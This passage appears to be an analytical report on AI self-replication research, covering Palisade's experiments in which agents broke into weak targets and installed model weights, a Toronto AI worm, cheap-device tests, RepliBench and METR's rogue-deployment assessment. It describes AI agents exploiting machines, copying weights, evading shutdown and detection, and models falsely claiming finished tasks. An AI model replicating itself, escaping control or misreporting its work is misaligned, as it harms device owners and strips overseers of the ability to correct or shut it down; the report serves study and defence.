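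This is very slow compared with malware. A traditional five-megabyte worm would cross the 100-megabit connection in under half a second. But a wait of a few hours isn't much of an obstacle if nobody is watching.

Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, argues in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos can't feasibly self-replicate at present because it needs so many resources. Transfer time is a minor obstacle, since sending even two terabytes would take only about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Developers' limits on outgoing data and the difficulty of finding hardware that can run such a model are much bigger obstacles.

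### The Palisade experiments

A May 2026 study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process, including the break-in. The researchers gave an agent on one machine the name and address of a target with a deliberately planted weakness, and told it to take control of the target and set up a working copy there. The targets had graphics processors that could run the copy. The team ran over 1,000 trials with different models, targets and instructions.

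Against the first target, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working replica in 33% of runs, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

The Claude and GPT figures are easy to misread because these models weren't copying themselves. According to a subheading in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate for self-replication rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Both numbers come from Claude models installing Qwen, as the article later explains. The highest success rate for a model copying itself was 33%.

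Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4 because both reached 33%, but the equal scores don't show that the two models are equally capable. Qwen3.6-27B was copying itself, whereas GPT-5.4 had to install a model more than four times as large that needed two graphics cards. But GPT-5.4 did the whole job in one session, while the Qwen agent had to hand over to a second agent halfway through.

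The published success rates leave out refusals, which makes a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 7% and 15%. The published rates are the right ones for measuring ability, and the refusals weren't dependable. The Qwen model refused 62% of the time in the first round of tests, never in the second and 78% of the time in the third. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can also train it further until it stops refusing.

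In the main runs, the agent and its target were in separate containers on one server, connected by a virtual network. The weights didn't have to travel between physical computers, so these success rates are little evidence of how well agents cope with a slow or unreliable connection.

### Where the attempts failed

The researchers recorded how far each run got. The table gives the number of runs that reached each stage against the first target.

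| Model | Runs without a refusal | Full control of the target | Weights on the target | Inference software started | Replica answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
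| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

An agent with full control of the target has a terminal on both machines and permission to do anything. Copying is still not trivial from that point on, because the last four columns clearly differ.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but moved the weights in only eight and got a working replica in two. GPT-5 took control 45 times but never got the inference software to start. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, took control in 35 runs, moved the weights in 35 and got a working replica in 29.

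Opus 4.6 was much better at a long job with many chances to make a mistake. The size of the weights can't explain the difference, because both Claude models had the same files to move and the same target. Moving 119 GB to a machine the model already controlled was hard for one of the best models of mid-2025 but close to trivial for one of the best models of early 2026.

In the stronger models, the most difficult stage also shifted from sending the weights to getting them to run. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and got the software started, but only six of the 26 servers it started answered a request. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B moved the weights in most of the runs in which they had control, but then failed in many runs while trying to start the software.

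Air and colleagues say most failures after the handover to a second agent came from transfers running out of time and from the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) overflowing, "rather than capability limits". This distinction seems doubtful, because keeping track of a long job within a limited context window is a large part of being able to do it, and running out of time is a predictable result of sending a very large file.

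The percentages are imprecise because each model had few runs. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be from 65% to 90%. The plausible range is 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 10% to 33% for the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The two Qwen ranges overlap, so the smaller model may not be better. The gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 is far too wide to be due to chance.

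### What ready-made tools change

The Palisade agents had general-purpose harnesses and had to work out the installation themselves. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, instead built an experimental worm around a 2025 open-weight model that fits on a single graphics card (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). They released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines.

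At first, the agent kept making syntax errors when it tried to set up its software on unfamiliar machines. The researchers then wrote tools that handled packaging, installation and launch, and left the model to deal with problems such as a missing library or a refused permission. With these tools, the agent started a copy of its software on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

None of those copies included the model. To save graphics cards, the researchers ran the model on shared hardware during the main experiments, so the worm never had to set it up on a new machine. They tested that step separately, on machines with real graphics cards. The agent produced a full copy, with its own model running, in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

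This is a higher rate than any Qwen model reached in the Palisade study, even counting only the runs in which the agent controlled the target. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different machines and models, but it suggests that good tools can make up for a lot of missing skill. Setting up a copy is mostly a routine that a programmer can automate once, and much of what the Palisade study measured was how well a model could improvise it. So "trivial" may fairly describe the job for an agent with the right tools, even when an agent without them usually fails.

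### From one machine to the next

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. After a successful run, they saved the state of the target machine, started a new set of runs from it, and gave the agent a new target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working replica in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second (10 of 114), and 6% at the third (6 of 94).

The targets had different weaknesses, so the falling rates don't prove that later copies were worse. The rates fell because more runs failed after the agent had broken in. It took full control of the target in 64% of runs at the first step, 94% at the second and 96% at the third.

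| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target | 30 | 107 | 90 |
| Weights on the target | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| Replica answered | 9 | 10 | 6 |

Every copy whose weights arrived at the first step worked, but fewer than half did at the later steps. Air and colleagues conclude that the replicas "mostly retain" the original's capabilities, which is probably true of the model itself, since its weights were the same. But the researchers had set up the first machine, while an agent had set up the machines that the later steps started from, and an untidy installation may have been harder to reproduce. The target also changed after the first step, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

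Each of these rates counts only runs that began from a successful copy, so the chance of an unbroken chain would be much lower than any one of them. When the agents had to launch the next step without the researchers' software, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B got a working replica in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16. The paper calls these results close to the ordinary rates for the first step. The larger model succeeded in 6% of these runs, compared with its ordinary first-step rate of 19%, although with so few successes the difference could be chance.

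One demonstration did use separate computers. The researchers rented four, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The agent took over the second computer, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started a new instance. That instance did the same to the third computer, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

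That is about 54 minutes per step, close to the average of 50 minutes that The Decoder reports. If the weights were in 16-bit form, each step moved 54 GB, so the transfer must have averaged at least 134 megabits per second, even if it took up the entire step. Data centres can easily provide that speed, but at a home upload speed of 20 megabits per second, each transfer would have taken six hours.

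According to Palisade, crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving between machines in the same region, but it would make shutting down the copies much more complicated legally. The paper is good evidence that a chain of this kind is possible, but it describes only one and gives no success rate.

### How weak the targets were

Security experts mostly accept the results but doubt that they would carry over to real networks. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly expects the outcome to look far less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". Watkins told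 Live Science that the agents carried out fairly standard intrusion tasks.

Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each target had one weakness that was easy to exploit and none of the defensive layers that a real system would have, such as intrusion detection. The targets also exposed login details for the whole server, which real web applications rarely do. The agent never had to find a target, because the researchers named it.

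The researchers think this last limitation is probably the main bottleneck. In the real world, an agent would have to find a server that it can reach and break into and that also has a suitable graphics processor. They didn't test this step, and their public simulator leaves it out. According to The Decoder, the simulator shows Opus producing 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, but only because it assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the tests. Palisade describes the figure as an upper limit.

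The researchers argue that their main contribution is what happens after the break-in, and that AI's hacking skills are improving separately. This is reasonable for the claim about copying. Weak targets raise the overall success rate, but they don't explain why Opus 4.6 could move and start a model so much more reliably than Opus 4. The argument is weaker on monitoring, because a system that watches for intruders could also interrupt the transfer.

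Some of the limitations could instead make the success rates an underestimate of what models can do now. The team didn't train any model for the task or tune the harness to suit a particular open-weight model, and either might have raised the rates. All the models tested were also available by early May 2026, so they are weaker than the best ones now.

### Whether anyone would notice

Routers and firewalls can record which machines exchange data and how much they send. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its size. If an office computer normally sends a few hundred megabytes a day and then sends 119 GB to a machine it has never contacted, a monitoring system that tracks volume should flag it. O'Reilly said that sending 100 GB through a company network after every break-in would be very conspicuous.

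Air and colleagues agree that a self-replicating agent would leave visible signs, including large transfers, unusual use of graphics processors and new inference software. But they argue that detection could still be difficult. The agents varied how they transferred the weights and how they set up the copies, so there was no single pattern to look for. Large transfers are also routine wherever people work with AI models. And each replication took only 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report from the security firm Mandiant.

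The comparison with 10 days is somewhat unfair because that figure covers intrusions in general, including those by attackers who take care to avoid notice, and moving 119 GB is conspicuous. The point about routine transfers is stronger because a full copy needs a machine with a powerful graphics processor, and many of those machines belong to organisations that regularly move large model files. O'Reilly's objection applies best to an ordinary office network, where few computers could run the copy.

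A worm can also avoid most of the 100 GB transfers. In the design that Guan and colleagues tested, only machines with graphics processors are meant to receive the model. The others receive just the agent software and send their requests to a machine that has the model. In the test network, 28 of the 33 machines had no graphics processor. Over 15 week-long runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines. Copies of the agent software alone aren't replicas in the strict sense, because they stop working if they can't reach a model.

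Monitoring software could still look for signs of this worm, which made connections on unusual network ports and used the same login details on one machine after another. The researchers deliberately left out features that would hide it, so a real attacker's version might be harder to spot. The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to run hundreds of times for each target. That would give defenders more time to react than they get with a traditional worm.

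Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small sections, so that a compromised machine can connect to only a few others. This would hinder a worm whether it carried 119 GB of weights or only a few small files. Their own test network had no active defences. It was also undivided, so every machine could reach every other, which they describe as a worst case.

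## The hardware and software a copy needs to run

Many computers can store a model's weights but can't run the model, so Guan and colleagues designed their worm to send most machines only its small agent software. Whether a machine can run a full copy depends on how much memory it has, how quickly its processor can read that memory, and whether suitable inference software exists for it.

### Memory for the weights

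Memory here means the fast working storage that a processor uses while a program runs. Computers have far less memory than disk space. A laptop with a one-terabyte drive and 16 GB of memory could store eight copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose files total 119 GB, but it doesn't have enough memory to load one.

The formula for the size of a weight file also gives the minimum memory needed to load it. The table compares Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in the Palisade demonstration, with Kimi-K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

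| | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights at 8 bits | 27 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Memory for the weights at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 500 GB |
| Graphics cards needed at 4 bits, with 80 GB each | 1 | 7 |
| Parameters used for each token | 27 billion | about 32 billion |

Stored at 4 bits per weight, the smaller model fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. Many homes and offices have such a card, which typically has 24 or 32 GB of memory.

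The larger model needs a much rarer machine. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) ran Kimi-K2.5 and four other large open-weight models on a single computer with 576 GB of memory, borrowed from a university group for a weekend. Only 96 GB of this was fast memory attached to the graphics processor, so most of the weights stayed in the slower 480 GB. The paper also used quantised versions of every model. A trillion parameters fit into 576 GB only if each takes up at most 4.6 bits.

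The strongest hosted models are probably larger still. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, 5 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 63 graphics cards with 80 GB each. Such a model has to run in a data centre, where its developer can watch it and switch it off. Even if a model of this size copied its weights out of the company, very few other places could run it.

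A computer can sometimes run a model that doesn't fit in its memory by rereading the weights from disk for every token, but this is slow. A fast drive might read 5 GB per second, so a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would take about 11 seconds to produce each token.

### Memory for the text being processed

A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For every token in the conversation, the inference software stores some intermediate results so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for each new token. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, or KV cache. If each token takes up $c$ bytes and the conversation is $T$ tokens long, the total memory needed is roughly

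$$M = N \times \frac{b}{8} + c \times T$$

where the first term is the size of the weights and the second is the size of the cache.

The value of $c$ varies widely between models. A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, puts it at about 5 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model. The post's formula gives about 250 kilobytes for Meta's older Llama 3 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up about 0.5 GB with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 25 GB with Llama 3 405B. These are estimates by one forum author, who suspects that DeepSeek's memory saving reduces quality somewhat.

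Memory beyond what the weights take up matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent accumulates a long record of commands and error messages. On a machine that can barely hold the weights, a model can answer short questions but can't keep enough of a long job in memory to finish it. A copy could therefore pass the usual test for a replica, which is answering a request, and still be unable to do what the original did.

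### Speed

To produce one token, the processor has to read every weight that the model uses for that token. When a model handles a single conversation, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If the memory delivers $B$ bytes per second and the model uses $W$ bytes of weights per token, the highest possible speed is

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{B}{W}$$

A data-centre graphics card can realistically read 2,000 GB per second from memory, and an ordinary desktop computer 80 GB. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits must read 13.5 GB of weights for each token, so the card could produce at most 148 tokens per second and the desktop about six. That is roughly reading speed, so an agent could work on the desktop if its task didn't need fast output.

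Kimi-K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, so a computer running it has to read only slightly more data per token than it would for Qwen3.6-27B. All the weights still have to be available, because nobody knows in advance which ones the next token will need. The main obstacle to running a trillion-parameter model is therefore the amount of memory needed to hold it. A machine with enough memory can often run it at a useful speed.

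Much smaller models run on very cheap hardware. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) installed a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small computer board that has 4 GB of memory and controls part of a house. The quantised file was 768 MB. The model read its prompts at about 37 tokens per second and wrote at about 13, and the board kept doing its normal job while the model ran.

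An agent would take longer to respond than those figures suggest because it has to read so much. At 37 tokens per second, reading 10,000 tokens of instructions and earlier output would take four and a half minutes before the model wrote anything.

Saxton's model was also not very capable. It passed six of eight simple checks, but when told to control only three listed devices, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. A four-billion-parameter version might have done better, but it needed about 3.6 GB of memory and the board had only 3 GB free. Saxton concludes that computing power is "no longer the hard part", which seems true of running some model on the board but less true of running a good one.

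### Software that suits the machine

A model file that fits in memory still needs inference software, called an inference engine, that works with the machine's processor and operating system. Several engines are free to download, but each supports only certain processors and file formats. Two copies with identical weights may also behave differently on different engines. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) examines how the choice of engine affects whether researchers can reproduce each other's results.

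Small devices are the hardest to run a model on, because a model uses many kinds of mathematical operation and an engine may support only some of them on a given chip. *AgentDP* (2026) describes a system that divides a model into parts and runs each part on an engine that supports it. AI agents work out which engines suit the device. The system is meant for ordinary product development, so that companies can put AI into appliances without having an engineer adapt every model by hand.

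Many of the Palisade runs failed at this stage, even though the targets had suitable graphics cards. Ready-made tools can make this stage easier, but a programmer can't prepare for every device in advance. Zhou and Freeman therefore think an AI replicator differs from ordinary malware in an important way, because the AI could work out how to use an unfamiliar device on its own.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

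Earlier experiments with full copies relied on machines with powerful graphics cards, which are expensive and whose owners tend to notice when somebody else is using them. In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Clark made taking over such machines sound like a complete solution. He called the Toronto worm "persistent" and "self-sufficient" because it could run its model on the machines it took over. In a study published on October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman investigated whether a replicator could do without powerful graphics cards, using three main experiments that tested different parts of the problem.

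To test whether cheap devices could run a reasonably capable model, researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box has 4 GB of memory, far too little for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they split the model into pieces, one per box. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

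At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, takes

$$\frac{1000}{0.39} \approx 2564 \text{ seconds}$$

which is about 43 minutes. In a whole day the boxes could write about 34,000 tokens. If an agent had to write 20,000 tokens to set up one copy of itself, the writing alone would take 14 hours, and it would need further time to read the results of its commands.

The researchers set up the 15 boxes themselves, so this experiment involved no replication. All 15 had to stay on because each held a different part of the model's weights.

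Another experiment tested whether a small model, with nine billion parameters, could install inference software on unfamiliar hardware. The nine types of hardware ranged from a small computer board to PCs with a top-end gaming graphics card, and the model succeeded on eight of them. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, identifies the model as Qwen3.5-9B and adds that it was installing a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

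The figure of eight out of nine counts types of hardware, not attempts. Nolan reports a success rate of 45% on the setup task before the model had notes from earlier copies. The researchers also gave the small model access to Claude Opus 4.8 for advice. According to 华尔街见闻, this didn't help because the small model couldn't produce useful questions when something complicated went wrong.

In the last experiment, which combined the stages, the researchers connected eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and placed an AI worm on one of them with instructions to spread. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five runs, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it reached seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them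 all in sequence.

### What spread and what stayed behind

The model that GLM-5.2 installed on each machine in that experiment was again Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model from 2024. The Dispute Index explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, and neither did Claude in the Palisade runs in which it installed Qwen.

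The authors worry most that a replicator spread over many household devices would have no central point to shut off. The system they tested did have one, the server running GLM-5.2. If someone had switched it off, the installed copies of Llama would have kept answering requests, but the worm would have lost the model that directed its spread. The worry therefore applies to a future system in which each copy runs a model good enough to make the next one.

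The experiment also left out most of the security that a real device might have. Each machine had an open connection that didn't require a login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and describe their success rate as an upper bound on the real-world rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, thinks the simplifications invalidate almost all of the result. In Nolan's article, he objects that the targets had no login by design, that the AI had direct orders to spread, and that code written by the researchers started it running. He argues that "the experiment was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate what the headline claimed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections.

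The objection that the model was told to spread is weak, because a criminal who wanted an AI worm would give it the same instruction. It would be strong only if the researchers had claimed that the model wanted to spread. The missing login is a stronger objection, but it mainly affects estimates of how often the worm would get in. The experiment could still measure whether a model can set up software on a machine once it has access, which other studies had covered least.

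Kurtzer is right that nothing in the experiment replicated itself in the strict sense. But Zhou and Freeman claim in their headline only that models "may be capable" of it, and they acknowledge that today's small models can't complete the process. They showed that large open-weight models have the skill and that small ones can run on cheap hardware. Their warning depends on one model having the skill and also being able to run on cheap hardware.

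### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved and estimated that, if the trend continued, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 on their tests by the end of 2026. They call the date a rough estimate. Replicators that carry their own weights might become possible soon after small models reach that level.

The forecast looks only about two and a half months ahead, so it depends little on the trend continuing. The Palisade experiments several months earlier also give it some support. In those experiments, Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30-billion-parameter limit, sometimes completed the full process on machines with good graphics cards and easily exploited weaknesses.

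As of early December 2026, the forecast's deadline is a few weeks away. Repeating the eight-machine test with a model below the size limit would settle the forecast directly. Saxton's test came after the forecast but is only weak evidence about it. The one-billion-parameter model in that test, which made up a garage light, is far from being able to replicate, but the forecast allows a model up to 30 times that size.

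The conclusion has a bigger problem than the date, because even if the forecast comes true exactly, the new model won't fit on one of the devices in the warning. A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 15 GB for its weights alone, and a TV box has 4 GB in total, some of which its operating system uses. The model would have to run across a group of boxes at about 0.39 tokens per second, or move to better hardware, such as gaming PCs. A model with GLM-5.2's skill could fit on a single box only if it had just a few billion parameters, and the forecast doesn't give a date for that.

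The researchers' 15 boxes were on one local network. Hijacked boxes would mostly be in different homes, with slower connections between them, and would have to pass data to one another for every token, so the real speed could be lower than 0.39 tokens per second. None of this makes a replicator on household devices impossible, but "months away" seems more credible for the skill than for the complete system.

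### Hard to shut down, but slow

Nobody, not even the company that trained the model, could switch off such a replicator from one place. Zhou and Freeman therefore recommend making devices harder to break into, but also want people to "prepare to deal with a world where they [the replicators] are here to stay" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

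Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Criminals have controlled large botnets, or networks of hijacked devices, for years. One of these, Kimwolf, infected more than two million devices at its peak, according to 华尔街见闻, and many of them were cheap TV boxes of the kind that Anthropic bought. Removing malicious software from millions of neglected devices was already a problem before anyone thought of putting a language model on them.

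An AI replicator would also spread more slowly than an ordinary worm. Zhou and Freeman estimate that its population would take days to double. It would be easier to notice, too, since an internet provider could see that a TV box had started sending gigabytes of data to other devices.

Slow growth can still produce many copies. If a population doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, a single copy would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. That would leave time to respond, but only if somebody noticed early and the owners of the devices could act. Many cheap devices never receive security updates, and their owners don't know the updates are needed.

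The computing power involved would be small. The researchers worked out what a botnet the size of Kimwolf could do if every 15 devices ran one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model. As 华尔街见闻 reports the calculation, the network would run about 133,000 copies and produce 80,000 tokens per second, as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre graphics cards. The speed measured on the TV boxes gives a lower total:

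$$133{,}000 \times 0.39 \approx 52{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}$$

On the same basis, two million hijacked devices would match the output of about 26 cards in a data centre, and each copy would still need 43 minutes to write a page and a half.

This makes it unlikely that anyone would build such a network for its computing power. A criminal would find it more useful for getting into devices that ordinary malware can't handle, which is the new part of the threat. The defences are mostly familiar, such as requiring a login on every connection, banning weak default passwords and watching for unusual traffic. They would work against a botnet with or without a language model, and the eight machines in Anthropic's test had none of them.

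## Keeping copies running and making more of them

A working replica has the same weights as the original, so it has the same abilities and general knowledge. The weights don't change while a model runs, so whatever an agent has learned on the job exists only in its current conversation and any notes it has saved. A replica lacks that knowledge unless it also gets the conversation or notes. The *SOCK* tests from 2025 showed that keeping this kind of context was a significant obstacle to lasting self-replication.

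A copy also needs a machine for as long as it runs. Air and colleagues estimate that suitable hardware rents for $1–2 an hour for Qwen3.6-27B and $5–8 an hour for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Over a 730-hour month, that is roughly $700–1,500 for the smaller model and $3,700–5,800 for the larger one. A hijacked machine costs nothing, but the copy lasts only until the owner notices and removes it.

### What more copies add

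Ten copies can do about ten times as much work as one if the work splits into separate pieces, but none of them is more capable than the original. If a model can't break into a well-defended server, ten copies probably can't either, because they have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes.

Extra copies help more with tasks that a model only sometimes gets right. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

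$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 7% chance of success per attempt, ten copies that each try once have a 52% chance of at least one success. A single copy trying ten times has the same chance, so the other nine only save time.

### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, from April 2025, is the most detailed public test of the skills a replicator would need. It was developed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *RepliBench* works backwards from an AI copying itself across the internet to four areas of skill this would require.

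| Area | What the agent has to do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider |
| Replicating onto compute | Install itself on new machines | Set up a copy that can then set up another |
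| Persistence | Keep its access and avoid returning to human control | Build a system for directing a network of machines |

The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families, although the same AISI post also gives the number of tasks as 65. The researchers ran everything in a sandbox and used simulated payment services and cloud providers where they could.

They tested seven models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted. These scores measure how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. By the formula above, a model needs only about a 7% chance per attempt to reach 50%. Ten attempts may be realistic for installing software but not for getting past a bank's identity check, since the bank could close the account after the first failure.

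Models did well at tasks with clear interfaces, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, choosing a machine of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, which required them to produce a fake ID and a matching selfie, and they struggled to set up agents that kept running reliably. AISI expected that better image generators would soon help with the fake IDs.

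Some failures had little to do with skill, so the scores may understate what the models could do. Models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, stopped early, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on.

### The rise from 5% to 60%

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, contains the most widely quoted figures about self-replication. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

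Sixty per cent is an average over separate tasks and not the chance of completing the whole process. If replication took four such tasks in a row, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be

$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13$$

Results also varied by task. The five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at getting money and computing power, but weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing.

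According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to. RepliBench was designed mainly to show that a model probably can't replicate if it can't do all of the component tasks. That was useful when models failed many of them, but the benchmark gives less reassurance as scores rise.

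AISI doesn't seem to have published newer RepliBench results. Its blog listed none up to late October 2026, though it did list a new benchmark in March that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. The latest public RepliBench scores are therefore more than a year old and are weak evidence about current models. Installing a copy on a new machine was one of the weak areas in 2025, but the Palisade experiments later found Claude Opus 4.6 far better at it than Opus 4. There is less recent evidence about persistence, because Palisade stopped its longest chain soon after the last copy started.

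### METR's argument about rogue replication

METR's 2024 rogue replication argument is about AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air and colleagues say METR was the first to treat such agents as a separate kind of threat. In METR's scenario, copies of an AI earn money to rent machines for more copies.

To keep running and pay for more copies, a copy has to earn more than it costs to run. Suppose it runs on a rented graphics card at $1.50 an hour, or about $1,100 a month. At hypothetical earnings of $1,000 a month, it eventually runs out of money. At $1,500, it has $400 left over each month and needs almost three months to save up for a second copy's first month. The second copy would also have to earn as much as the first, which gets harder if thousands of copies are offering the same service or running the same scam.

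The copies would also need somewhere to run. Rented machines usually require an account and a means of payment, and identity checks were among the tasks that models failed in 2025. Stolen machines are free but easier to lose. The population would also have to replace copies faster than people remove them, so it would need either good hiding places or very quick growth.

None of this seems impossible in principle, since human criminals already rent servers under false names and live off fraud. The main uncertainty is whether an AI could do all of it for months without help, which no public experiment has tested.

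METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses an earlier stage of the problem, whether models inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. For this assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how the companies monitored them.

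METR divided the evidence into means (what agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness agents could achieve to increase substantially within months.

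A rogue deployment can happen without self-replication. Agents inside a company could start extra instances on servers that already hold the weights. They wouldn't have to copy the weights, which is the hardest step for a hosted model, but the company could still switch off the servers.

The report is probably the best outside evidence on this question, because few outsiders see companies' internal models. But the companies took part voluntarily, could withdraw without anyone finding out, and could remove information about themselves. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it didn't consider solidly defensible or especially relevant. It planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

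### When a chain of copies dies out

Suppose each copy makes one attempt to set up another copy, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. There is certainly one machine at the start. There is a probability $p$ of a second, $p^2$ of a third, and so on. The expected number of machines is

$$1 + p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate against Palisade's first target, this comes to 1.5 machines, including the one where the chain began. Most chains would end without a copy. About one in 27 would produce three copies in a row, as Palisade's demonstration across four countries did.

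Air and colleagues measured rates of 19%, 9% and 6% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B across the three steps. At those rates, a chain would average about 1.2 machines, and roughly one chain in 900 would get through all three steps.

These chains die out because each copy gets only one attempt. If each copy makes $m$ attempts against different targets, it produces $mp$ new copies on average. The population dies out if $mp$ is below one and tends to grow if it is above one, the same threshold epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. With a one-in-three success rate, two attempts per copy would give a total of three machines on average. With four attempts per copy, the population would tend to grow without limit, although it would still die out about 43% of the time from early bad luck.

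A real copy might make far more than four attempts. If it tried once an hour and lasted ten days, the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, it could make 240 attempts. Even at a 6% success rate, it would produce about 14 new copies if it kept finding suitable machines as weakly defended as those in the tests.

That condition is very unlikely to hold, since a target needs both a powerful graphics processor and a weakness the agent can exploit. Attempts also aren't fully independent, because a copy that fails on one server will probably fail on similar ones. But a low success rate alone gives little protection, because the number of suitable targets and how quickly copies are removed matter more.

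The 81% success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't belong in the chain formula. Putting it in gives an average of more than five machines, but that would require every new copy to be as good at the job as Opus. Opus was installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which manages only 19% itself. The correct average is

$$1 + 0.81 \times \frac{1}{1-0.19} = 2$$

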